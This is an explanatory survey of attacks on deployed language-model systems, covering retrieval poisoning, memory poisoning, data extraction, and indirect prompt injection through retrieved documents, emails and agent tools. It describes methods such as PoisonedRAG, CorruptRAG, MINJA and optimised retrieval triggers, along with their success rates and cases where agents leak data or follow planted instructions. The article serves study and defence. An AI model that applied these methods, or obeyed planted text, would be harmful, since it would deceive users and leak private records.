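# Infrastructure Attacks on Language Model Deployments: Data Extraction, Retrieval Poisoning and Self-Copying Prompts

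## What is an infrastructure attack on a language model?

An infrastructure attack on a language model is an attack on the systems around the model: the documents it searches, the notes it keeps between conversations, the applications it can operate and the servers that run it. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Companies seldom deploy an LLM alone. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to deployed systems, defines an LLM system as a set of software components that puts a model to work. These may include a user interface, databases, programming interfaces and modules that process the model's inputs and outputs. Outsiders can add text to many of these components or take text from them.

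An infrastructure attacker may never talk to the assistant. It can be enough to leave text where the assistant will read it when somebody else asks a question. If the text contains instructions, security researchers call the method indirect prompt injection. It differs from a jailbreak, probably the best-known attack on a chatbot, in which the attacker types a prompt that makes the model ignore its developer's safety rules. Moia and colleagues observe that the literature often treats "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as interchangeable. This is unfortunate, because an injection replaces the model's task, and the new task may be something that no safety rule forbids, such as forwarding an email.

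### One question through a company assistant

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how much the company will pay for a hotel in Lisbon. The company's travel policy wasn't in the model's training data, so the assistant has to look it up. In this design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds documents relevant to the question and gives both to the model.

The company has to fill the document store before anyone can search it. Software splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Often, many people outside the firm can add text to the store. SecureLayer7's *RAG poisoning*, a page from a security-testing company, lists help-desk attachments, PDFs that customers submit, feeds from partners, scraped web pages and wikis that any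 employee can edit. The store can hold most of an organisation's internal documents, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques that an American non-profit maintains. It may also hold passwords and access keys that somebody added by accident.

When the question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too. Normally only the employee writes the text at this step, and whoever runs the embedding service and keeps its logs can read it. But some assistants start work when an email or a new document comes in. MITRE lists such triggers among the things an attacker may try to discover, because they let an outsider start the assistant without involving an employee.

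Next comes the retriever, the component that picks the *k* stored passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's (the "top *k*"). A common measure is the cosine similarity between the question's list *q* and the passage's list *d*:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so that larger numbers alone don't raise the score. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a simplified example can use two per text. If the hotel question is (0.9, 0.1), the travel policy (0.8, 0.2) and the canteen menu (0.1, 0.9), the policy scores about 0.99 and the menu about 0.22, so the system sends only the policy to the model.

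That formula has no term for who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so a brochure that a Lisbon hotel emailed to the travel desk might score as well as the policy itself. Attackers can exploit this through retrieval poisoning, which means planting text in a source that a RAG system searches, so that the system retrieves the text and its output changes. MITRE adds that attackers can often work out which sources a system indexes, either from its public documentation or by asking it questions and watching what it refers to.

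At this step, the assistant usually searches with its own permissions, which may exceed the employee's. MITRE notes that companies sometimes give agents access to data that ordinary users cannot open directly. An employee who isn't allowed to open a file may therefore still be able to learn what it contains by asking the assistant. Data extraction means obtaining private data this way, by querying a system and reading its answers or other signals.

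The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. *RAG and ruin* (Barlow, 2026) describes how the system adds the retrieved documents to the prompt and the model then generates its answer from the question and the documents together. The context has several authors. The developer wrote the standing instructions, the employee wrote the question, and each retrieved passage came from whoever last edited it. The employee sees only the answer, although it may reveal some of the other text.

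If the employee then asks for a booking, the assistant has to act. A model that can act through tools, such as sending email, editing files or running code, is an agent, and the link that lets it read from or write to another application is a connector. The model produces a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. A connector that reads a mailbox brings in text from anybody who knows the address. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers attacks that place content where an agent's tool will fetch it. A connector that writes can expose data to anyone the agent can send to. MITRE describes this as exfiltration, in which attackers use the legitimate tools of the victim's own assistant to send private data to an outsider in emails, shared documents or customer records.

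Last, the assistant may save a note, such as that this employee travels to Lisbon every spring. MITRE explains that because memory features take their entries from normal conversation, an instruction in a document or web page can also add one. Planting text in the saved notes is called memory poisoning. The planted text is included in every later session that loads the notes, whatever the employee asks about. Shared threads have the same problem even without a memory feature, because one hostile message in a group channel can affect how an agent answers everyone who uses the channel afterwards.

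### Why a document can act as a command

At most of these steps the damage depends on one property of language models. Before the model processes the context, software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and joins them into a single sequence. The model then computes

p(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the hotel's brochure all enter the calculation as *x*'s. None of them arrives by a separate channel.

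Older software can usually keep instructions and data apart. A programmer who writes a database query can send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never executes the data, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Developers put markers into the context to show where the instructions end and a document begins, and they train models to give the developer's instructions more weight. This helps, but the model has only learned to follow the markers, and this learned behavior can fail on an input unlike those in training.

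Two entries in MITRE's catalogue concern the markers around retrieved text. In one, the attacker learns which special characters a RAG application uses to separate retrieved text from the user's question, and can then use them to confuse the model. In the other, the attacker writes a passage that contains a false document with its own title, author and date. When the retriever returns the passage, the model mistakes the false document for a separate search result. Because the false document has no entry of its own in the database, monitoring tools miss it and an administrator cannot delete it directly.

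Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would block ordinary uses. An employee may ask an assistant to fill in a form using the guidance on page two, or to deal with the requests in this morning's email. The assistant has to follow some of the instructions it finds there and disregard others, depending on what the employee wanted, which may not be clear from the text. A sentence in the brochure that tells the assistant to book this hotel and skip the approval step is worded much like a line of the travel policy. How often a model obeys such sentences varies with the model and the wording, and has to be measured. An attacker can try this wherever outside text reaches the model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, quotes one industry guide as placing the exposed surface "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

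### What the definition covers

The term "infrastructure attack" in this sense comes from *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The survey uses the term for attacks that inject material into the structures that support a model, extract material from them, or "somehow" modify them. The hotel brochure is an example of injection, and coaxing the assistant into repeating confidential files is an example of extraction. An example of modification would be an attacker editing an agent's configuration file, which changes the standing instructions of every agent that shares the file.

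Purpura and colleagues define both categories broadly. Injections include false material in Wikipedia that a model later consults, as well as bad data in a training set, which affects the model long before anyone asks it a question. Extractions include the recovery of private data and the theft of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

They contrast infrastructure attacks with three other classes:

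- *Prompt-based attacks* use ordinary language to get around a model's safeguards, through role-play for instance. They are especially common as black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the internals of the target.
- *Token-based attacks* take a malicious prompt that already exists and vary its surface. The attacker swaps in synonyms or symbols, changes the encoding, uses a cipher, or translates the prompt into a language that is rare in the training data.
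- *Gradient-based attacks* are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. The attacker has a request *x* and a reply *y* in which the model agrees to it, and searches for an added string *s* that makes log p(*y* | *x*, *s*) as large as possible. The model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would alter that probability, guide the search. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, though some also work on models whose internals the attacker never saw.

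The scheme sorts attacks by two different criteria. "Prompt-based", "token-based" and "gradient-based" describe how an attacker composes a text, while "infrastructure" describes where the text goes in or where the data comes out. One attack can easily fit both descriptions. Purpura and colleagues list indirect prompt injection as a prompt-based attack, then discuss it again a few paragraphs later as the typical danger for RAG systems and agents. Their infrastructure class also includes *Pandora* (2024), by Gelei Deng and colleagues, in which poisoned documents deliver a jailbreak.

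Retrieval poisoning and indirect prompt injection overlap, but they are not the same, because a poisoned document need not contain an instruction. A false hotel limit stated as fact may be enough to make the assistant give the wrong answer, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

Other researchers define the term differently. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of fifty attacks, reserves "infrastructure" for deployments, storage, networks, servers and hardware. This category includes ransomware and the theft of information through response times or power consumption. The paper classifies indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and the extraction of training data as attacks on the model. Two authors can therefore use "infrastructure attacks" to mean different attacks.

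### How the official catalogues sort the same attacks

None of the three most widely used catalogues has a heading for infrastructure attacks in Purpura's sense. Each has a different purpose and organizes its material differently.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks ten risks to applications that use language models. The current edition, published in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Data and model poisoning has its own entry further down, as do weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the category that covers RAG pipelines. The hotel brochure could fall under several of these categories. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records that the new edition kept all ten categories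 from the previous one but widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure", which covers any part of the context that users should not see and an attacker can read back. Autonomous agents have had a separate list since December 2025. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of danger more than the number of recorded attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that few prompt injection incidents have been recorded.

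MITRE sorts techniques by what the attacker does at each stage, so a single operation covers many entries. Identifying the sources a system indexes is one technique, writing a passage that the retriever will rank highly is another, and getting it into the index is a third. MITRE has separate entries for poisoning memory, collecting data from RAG databases, exfiltrating data through an agent's tools, and self-replicating prompts, which make a model reproduce them in output that other systems will read. It also labels each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. In the July 2026 release, RAG poisoning, memory poisoning and prompt self-replication are Demonstrated, while exfiltration through tools is Realized.

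*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attacks on generative AI mainly by whether the attacker aims to damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. It has further headings for misuse and the supply chain. Indirect prompt injection appears under each of the first three headings, which is reasonable because the same planted passage could stop the assistant from answering, make it answer wrongly or make it give away a file.

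MITRE's arrangement is probably the most useful of the three for someone defending a system, because each entry identifies a place where a particular person can write or read. OWASP maps its ten risks to both of the other catalogues, making it easier to move between the three.

### A claim to test

Purpura and colleagues' definition of an infrastructure attack does not require technical skill or a good deal of computing power, though people often describe these attacks as needing both. Zahid and colleagues lend that description some support by rating most attacks in their infrastructure class as highly complex, but that class covers servers and hardware and leaves out poisoned documents.

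Anyone can edit an open wiki or email a company's support address. But it may be much harder to get one passage into the top five out of several million, get it past a filter, or make it work on a model that the attacker cannot inspect. Some researchers use gradient methods for these problems, which require computing power and access to a model's internals. So for each attack it matters what the attackers in the experiment knew about the target, how many queries and how much computing they used, and whether a cruder, handwritten version would have done nearly as well.

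## How does planted text change what a model answers?

A planted text changes an answer only if the retriever selects it for the question and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. These two requirements can conflict. A passage that only repeats the employee's question about hotels in Lisbon will score very high with the retriever, but it contains no false hotel limit. A careful paragraph about a false limit might produce the wrong answer every time the model reads it, but rank two-hundredth in the store and never be retrieved.

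### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, stated the problem formally. An attacker picks *M* questions and, for each question *Q*ᵢ, a false answer *R*ᵢ. Call the document store *D* and the set of planted texts Γ. Then *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ) stands for the *k* texts that the retriever returns once the store contains both. The attacker wants to make this fraction as large as possible:

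(1/*M*) Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(*Q*ᵢ, *E*(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ]

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 when it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

Solving this directly would take the full contents of the store and the parameters of the model, which outsiders rarely have. Zou and colleagues instead look for texts that meet two simpler conditions. For a planted text *P*, a question *Q* and a false answer *R*, these are:

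- *Retrieval condition:* *P* ∈ *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ Γ). The planted text is among the top *k*.
- *Generation condition:* LLM(*Q*, *P*) = *R*. The model gives the false answer when the planted text is the only text in its context.

Meeting both conditions makes the attack more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it, because in a working system the model usually receives the planted text along with genuine passages that may contradict it.

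Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict between the conditions by writing each text in two parts, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. The retrieval part *S* makes the text rank highly, and the generation part *I* contains the false claim.

The attacker first has a language model write *I*, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then gives a model the passage and the question and checks whether the model produces the false answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for another passage. On average, one to three queries per text were enough, and the model that writes the passage need not be the one under attack.

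The retrieval part depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and simply copies the question, since few texts resemble a question more than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a retriever that anyone can download. The attacker then solves

*S* = argmax over *S*′ of sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*S*′ ⊕ *I*)),

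where *f*_Q and *f*_T are the functions that compute embeddings for questions and for stored texts. The search begins with the question and swaps words wherever the retriever's gradients indicate that a swap would raise the score. It took about 26 seconds per text. "White-box" refers only to the retriever here. In both versions, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the model that answers.

### Five places in a store of five million

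An example with invented numbers shows why a few planted texts can be enough to change a model's answer. Suppose the company's store holds five million passages, the system returns the top five, and the true hotel limit for Lisbon is €180. An attacker plants five texts that each repeat the question and state a limit of €400.

| Rank | Before the attack | Score | After the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
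| 1 | Travel policy | 0.84 | Planted text A | 0.95 |
| 2 | Last year's travel policy | 0.81 | Planted text B | 0.94 |
| 3 | Questions about expenses | 0.78 | Planted text C | 0.93 |
| 4 | Report on a trip to Lisbon | 0.73 | Planted text D | 0.92 |
| 5 | Hotel booking form | 0.71 | Planted text E | 0.90 |

The travel policy now ranks sixth, so the model never receives it. The five passages it does receive all give €400, and none mentions €180. If the model answers €400, it has summarized those passages accurately.

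The planted texts had to compete only with the few passages closest to the question, out of five million in the store. They needed to score above 0.71 to take one of the five places and above 0.84 to take all five. Adding another ten million canteen menus to the store would not change those thresholds, because the menus would all score far below 0.71. A larger store protects the employee only if it contains more passages close to this particular question.

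Retrieving more texts helps somewhat. If the system returned ten passages, the context would again include the five genuine ones, and the model would have to handle the contradiction. The same happens if the attacker can plant only text A, which would then appear above four genuine passages.

### What PoisonedRAG achieved

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on 100 factual questions from each of three public benchmarks. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages, with about 8.8 million. HotpotQA questions often require combining several facts. For each question, the researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages.

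The black-box version succeeded against PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Before the attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Black-box success was between 88% and 98% on all the other models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several small open models. These models are several generations old, so the numbers are best read as a record of what was possible in 2024.

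Knowing the retriever barely helped the attacker. With PaLM 2, the white-box attack, which optimises the planted text for a known retriever, succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of the questions, no better than copying the question into the text. The optimised texts reached the top five results slightly more often, but Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps damaged the meaning a little, and that a copied question also helps the model connect the false claim to what the user asked.

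Comparisons with cruder texts show that the question and the false claim both matter. Planting only the question succeeded 2% to 6% of the time, even though the retriever returned the planted copies almost every time. Planting only the false claim worked on 69% of the questions from Natural Questions and 57% from MS-MARCO, where just over a third of the planted claims reached the top five results. On HotpotQA it worked every time, because the claims closely resembled the questions. A string built with gradients, like those attackers use for jailbreaks, succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time because the retriever never returned it.

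An attack counts as successful in these rates if the false answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. This can overstate success, because a reply could mention the false answer in order to reject it. On Natural Questions, the researchers also read the replies themselves, and their rates for the black-box attack were within about five points of the automatic ones.

Black-box attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against a chatbot built on 21 million Wikipedia passages, but only 52% to 72% of the time against an agent that could search several times before answering. A real user won't phrase the question exactly as the attacker did, but when GPT-4 reworded the questions, success fell only to 87%, 93% and 79%, probably because rewording a question doesn't change its embedding much.

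Success also declined once the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted, but the planted texts didn't have to be in the majority. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against planted texts. With the filters off and fifty texts retrieved, at most five of them planted for the question, attacks succeeded 67%, 87% and 64% of the time on the three benchmarks. Many of the other texts presumably didn't answer the question at all.

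### One text instead of five

Planting five coordinated texts is difficult for an attacker. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in an internal knowledge base, but not reliably control several documents. Most research since 2025 has therefore limited the attacker to one text per question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first checked how many relevant passages a planted text would compete with. For each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, they retrieved five passages from an unpoisoned store and had a model judge which were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. A single planted text is therefore often retrieved alongside one or two passages with the right answer, plus a few that are only on the same subject.

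Even so, the two-part design works less well when the attacker is limited to one text. Under that limit, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 52% to 83% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests on four GPT models. The planted text states the false answer but contains no explanation of why the other passages contradict it.

The CorruptRAG attack plants text that explains why other documents contradict it. After copying the question, the attacker writes that many outdated documents give the right answer but that recent data support the false one. The attacker has to know the right answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. The success rate rose to between 84% and 98%. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as ordinary prose so that it may also affect answers to related questions.

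Zhang and colleagues also added more correct passages to the context on Natural Questions. The success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to about 80%. This suggests that CorruptRAG succeeds because its text describes the correct passages as obsolete, which makes adding more of them less effective.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that plants a single false text to change a model's answer to a question involving several linked facts. A single false text is at a disadvantage because models tend to prefer answers that several documents repeat and answers that match what they learned in training. AuthChain uses GPT-4 to list the people, places and relations in the question and write a passage that covers all of them, whereas genuine passages often cover only one link each. GPT-4 checks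 the passage for gaps and revises it, 1.3 times on average. It then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date, which are meant to outweigh what the model learned in training.

Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. It did this without copying the question into the planted text. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *CamoDocs* that such copying makes planted texts easy to filter.

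*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) expanded CorruptRAG's brief remark into a whole story. The planted passage describes the right answer as once accepted, recounts made-up events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly agree on the new one. In the paper's example, about who played a part in a 1995 film, the passage claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an old labelling error. If a test model doesn't give the false answer after reading the passage, the attacker's model revises the passage, up to twice.

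ToxicRAG succeeded on 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and which of four small models answered. Lu and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks on the same benchmarks, again with one planted text per question.

| Attack, one text per question | Success in earlier tests | Success in Lu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–83% (Zhang and colleagues) | 22–46% |
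| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | 78–87% (averages over six models) | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | – | 61–91% |

Each of the earlier attacks did worse than before. Lu and colleagues used different models and a different retriever, and had a language model judge whether each reply adopted the false claim, which is a stricter test than checking whether the false answer appears in the reply. The ranking is tentative because each result comes from a single run and the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions.

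The stores were also very small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones. Because nearly half of the store was planted, getting into the top five was easy, and the experiment mainly tested the generation condition. MS-MARCO, with about 9,000 genuine passages, was closer to a real search. There the retriever returned no planted text for about a third of the questions, and ToxicRAG's success dropped to 61–63%, so most of its failures were probably failures of retrieval. PoisonedRAG's copied questions got a planted text into the top five 88% of the time, but the model adopted the false answer much less often. ToxicRAG's more natural text ranked lower but had more influence over the answer.

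Single-text attacks became practical because the top five retrieved passages usually contain little that contradicts the planted one, and because language models can now write and test a plausible passage in a couple of tries. Companies use RAG because a model's training data go out of date, so developers want the model to follow a newer document when it contradicts what the model learned. Single-text attacks also exploit this preference, since a false passage written as an update looks like a document the model should follow, and the text alone may not show whether the update is real.

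Researchers now disagree about how openly the planted text should contradict the correct answer. In *DenialRAG*, from August 2026, the passage names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason. Two months later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* that well-trained recent models often resist such open contradiction and rely on the genuine passages or their own knowledge. Their attack omits the refutation and had the best overall results of the single-text attacks they compared, across three benchmarks and four open-weight configurations. The best wording probably depends on the model, so an attacker who cannot query the target has to guess.

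### Four aims

All of these attacks try to produce one false answer to one question the attacker has chosen in advance, but planted text can serve other aims. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 studies whose main contribution is an attack. In 42 of them, the attacker plants material before retrieval. In most of the 42, the attacker tries to corrupt the answer, and in some, the attacker tries to stop the system from answering at all.

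Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied planted texts that make a system refuse to answer. They call such a text a blocker, and count a question as jammed if the system answered it before the blocker entered the store but not afterwards. One part of the blocker gets it retrieved, and the other provokes the refusal. To build the second part, the attacker starts with 50 identical punctuation marks and changes them step by step, guided by the system's replies, until it replies that it has no information. This took 160 rounds on average. The attacker needs no access to the system's internals but does need a great many replies from it, whereas a PoisonedRAG attacker needs no replies. A refusal may also attract less attention than a false answer, because an employee who hears that the assistant has no information on hotel limits will probably assume that nobody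 wrote any down.

Some planted text changes a model's behaviour only when a particular word, phrase or topic appears in the request. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted a handful of false examples in an agent's memory or document store. Each example contains an ordinary request, a trigger phrase and the action that the attacker wants. The attacker optimises the trigger so that any request containing it will retrieve the false examples. A driving agent, for instance, could behave normally until the trigger appears and then brake suddenly. The attack works only if somebody writes the false examples into the store and gets the trigger into a user's request. Xu and colleagues describe some later attacks that use natural topics as triggers, which users will mention without any help from the attacker.

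The last aim is to make the model follow a hidden instruction, which is indirect prompt injection delivered through the retriever. The planted text still needs a part that gets it retrieved, but the second part is an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version containing a copy of the question and an instruction to give a particular answer. A single text of this kind succeeded 64% to 95% of the time, better than a single PoisonedRAG text in most cases. But these texts are much easier to detect. On Natural Questions, a detector based on a language model caught 95% of them and only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. Attackers may accept that risk because an instruction can also make an agent send a file or make a model copy the instruction into its own output.

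A false answer, a refusal or a triggered answer would leave the employee in Lisbon with a wrong idea of the hotel limit, but a hidden instruction could lead to a booking.

### How a false memory gets in

Memory poisoning succeeds only if the assistant saves the false record, retrieves it later for a relevant request, and acts on it.

A web page can be enough for the first stage. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proof of concept from the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant reads web pages through a separate browser tool. The attacker publishes what looks like an advisory about emergency bookings, with a paragraph hidden from human readers. The tool downloads the page, and another program extracts the text for the model, keeping the hidden paragraph but discarding the formatting that concealed it. The assistant then saves the paragraph's claim that a certain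 company is the official provider for emergency bookings as a useful fact.

In the version TechRadar recounts in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, an airline cancels the user's flight a month later. When the user asks what to do, the assistant recommends the attacker's company, even though the web page could have disappeared long before then.

Forcepoint's example shows how the attack works, but not how often it succeeds. Researchers at New Mexico State University tested a similar attack, GhostWriter, which hides false memories in outside content. The agents saved about 98% of the false memories and later acted on about 60%, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*. In other experiments, agents also acted on less than they saved, and the gap can be much larger.

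### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

Some agents save each request with the reasoning behind its answer. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the saved records of the most similar requests and uses them as worked examples. If all users share one memory, a false example that one person creates can affect everyone else.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack on this design. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies. For example, if the agent looks up hospital records, the attacker might want questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

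1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a remark implying that the agent should look under patient B instead.
2. The agent's reasoning now begins with a step that links A to B, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step. It goes on to look up patient B, and the agent saves the question together with this reasoning.
3. The attacker sends the question again with a shorter remark. The agent retrieves the record it has just saved, follows the same pattern and saves a new one.
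4. After several rounds the remark has disappeared. What remains is a normal question about patient A, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B.
5. A doctor later asks about patient A. The saved questions closely resemble the doctor's, so the agent retrieves them as examples and repeats the redirection.

The gradual shortening helps meet the retrieval condition, since a record containing a strange remark would look less like the doctor's question. The bridging step helps meet the generation condition by giving the agent a reason to switch from one patient to the other.

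Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent with two hospital databases, a shopping agent and an agent that answers exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each pair of patients, drugs, products or terms, they sent 10 or 15 attack queries mixed with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries, and later followed it for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The second figure was 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o, but 57.0% for patient records in MIMIC-III, one of the hospital databases. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed except on the exam questions, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

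### How well it works in a memory already in use

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these conditions were idealised, because a system that has been running for months will have saved many legitimate records. They first repeated the attack on a health-record agent with an empty memory. They wrote 50 versions of the misleading remark and used each in a two-query attack. GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so in 53%. These rates were roughly in line with MINJA's result for patient records.

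Then they put six legitimate records into the memory before the attack. Four were general health queries, and two were correct answers about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell to about 7% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama.

The two models seem to have resisted for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of successful injection also fell, from 100% to 27%, because the legitimate records about the patient were more similar to the new question and pushed the false ones out of the top three. Llama's injection rate stayed close to 100%, yet it never returned the wrong patient's data. Sunil and colleagues think Llama followed the pattern of the correct examples. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference.

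This is a striking drop for only six records, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the attack is. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients, and besides having a fuller memory, their test used a weaker attack, with two to four queries where Dong and colleagues' attacker sent fifteen. Sunil and colleagues' agent also compared requests by counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other, which gives any record that mentions only patient A an advantage over one that mentions both patients.

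Dong and colleagues had also tested fuller memories. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on the other hospital database and the shopping agent. None of those harmless queries mentioned the patient, drug or product under attack. Two records in the January study did, and they probably explain its different result. If so, the total size of a memory matters less than how much it already contains about the target, just as the size of a document store matters less than the few passages closest to the question. A new patient or a newly approved supplier would then be the easiest target. No experiment has combined a persistent attacker with a memory that holds months of genuine records about the victim.

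News coverage has confused the two studies. TechRadar reports that MINJA achieved its high success rates on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but those are the models from the January study.

MINJA also requires a memory shared by several users. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could get around separate memories by taking over the victim's account, but that is a different and harder attack. An attacker targeting a personal assistant with its own memory would more likely hide a paragraph in a web page or email.

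More recent work looks beyond false statements. The benchmark *MemForm* (October 2026) covers attackers who influence what an agent learns from, including tool results and feedback. It also examines how the agent's behaviour depends on which experiences it keeps and the order in which they arrive. Checking each saved record for false claims might miss these effects.

The delay also makes such attacks hard to detect. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both kinds could pass tests that examined each step separately, because every step looked normal until the effects appeared in a later interaction.

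## Does retrieval poisoning work outside benchmark conditions?

Retrieval poisoning does work outside benchmarks, but less reliably than success rates above 90% suggest. Most of those rates come from experiments that gave the attacker four advantages:

- *The exact question.* The attacker knows in advance what the user will ask.
- *Write access.* The planted text is already in the store when the test begins.
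- *A simple retriever.* The system ranks passages by embedding similarity alone and passes the top few straight to the model.
- *Little competing evidence.* Few of the retrieved passages contradict the planted one.

The first advantage, knowing the target in advance, is very common. The attacker had it in 33 of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues classified, and 14 of the 15 studies devoted to evaluation also relied mainly on fixed targets. This advantage may matter less than it seems, since PoisonedRAG still succeeded on most questions after they were reworded, so an attacker mainly has to guess the subject.

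Removing write access stops the attack altogether, but almost anyone can add text to a mailbox or a search engine's index. Even when an attacker can add text, a text tuned for one document store may fail in another. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested three attacks on a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. The retriever never returned texts optimised for other collections, but it ranked texts optimised with the vendor's own embedding model first or second every time.

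### The retrieval barrier

Many studies of indirect prompt injection don't test retrieval. For example, the hostile text may be in the latest email, and the user asks about the latest email. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a retriever would return such a text for an ordinary question. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and planted one text per question. Each text was an instruction to ignore everything else and give a fixed answer. Without further help, none of these texts ranked among the top five results.

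Chang and colleagues therefore divide the planted text into a *trigger fragment*, which only has to get the text retrieved, and an *attack fragment*, which contains the instruction. PoisonedRAG has a similar two-part design, but here the trigger is a short string of tokens that a search algorithm finds. For a question *q* and an attack fragment *A*, the attacker looks for the trigger *x* that maximises

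f(*x*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* ‖ *A*)),

where *E* computes the embedding and ‖ joins two texts. The attacker can't see the fifth-ranked genuine passage, whose score the planted text has to beat, and so can only push f(*x*) as high as possible.

The algorithm requires no access to the embedding model's internals, only the ability to send it texts and receive their embeddings, which several companies sell as a service. It scores random strings, then generates new ones that resemble the best so far. It scores up to 150,000 strings per question, which costs $0.21 with OpenAI's model.

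Triggers of five to ten tokens gave near-perfect retrieval on seven of the 11 collections. MS-MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder. On those two, the retrieval rate typically passed 80% with about 15 tokens, so the paper's headline claim of near-100% retrieval on all 11 is slightly overstated. The usual black-box method, copying the question into the text, achieved only about 20% on ArguAna.

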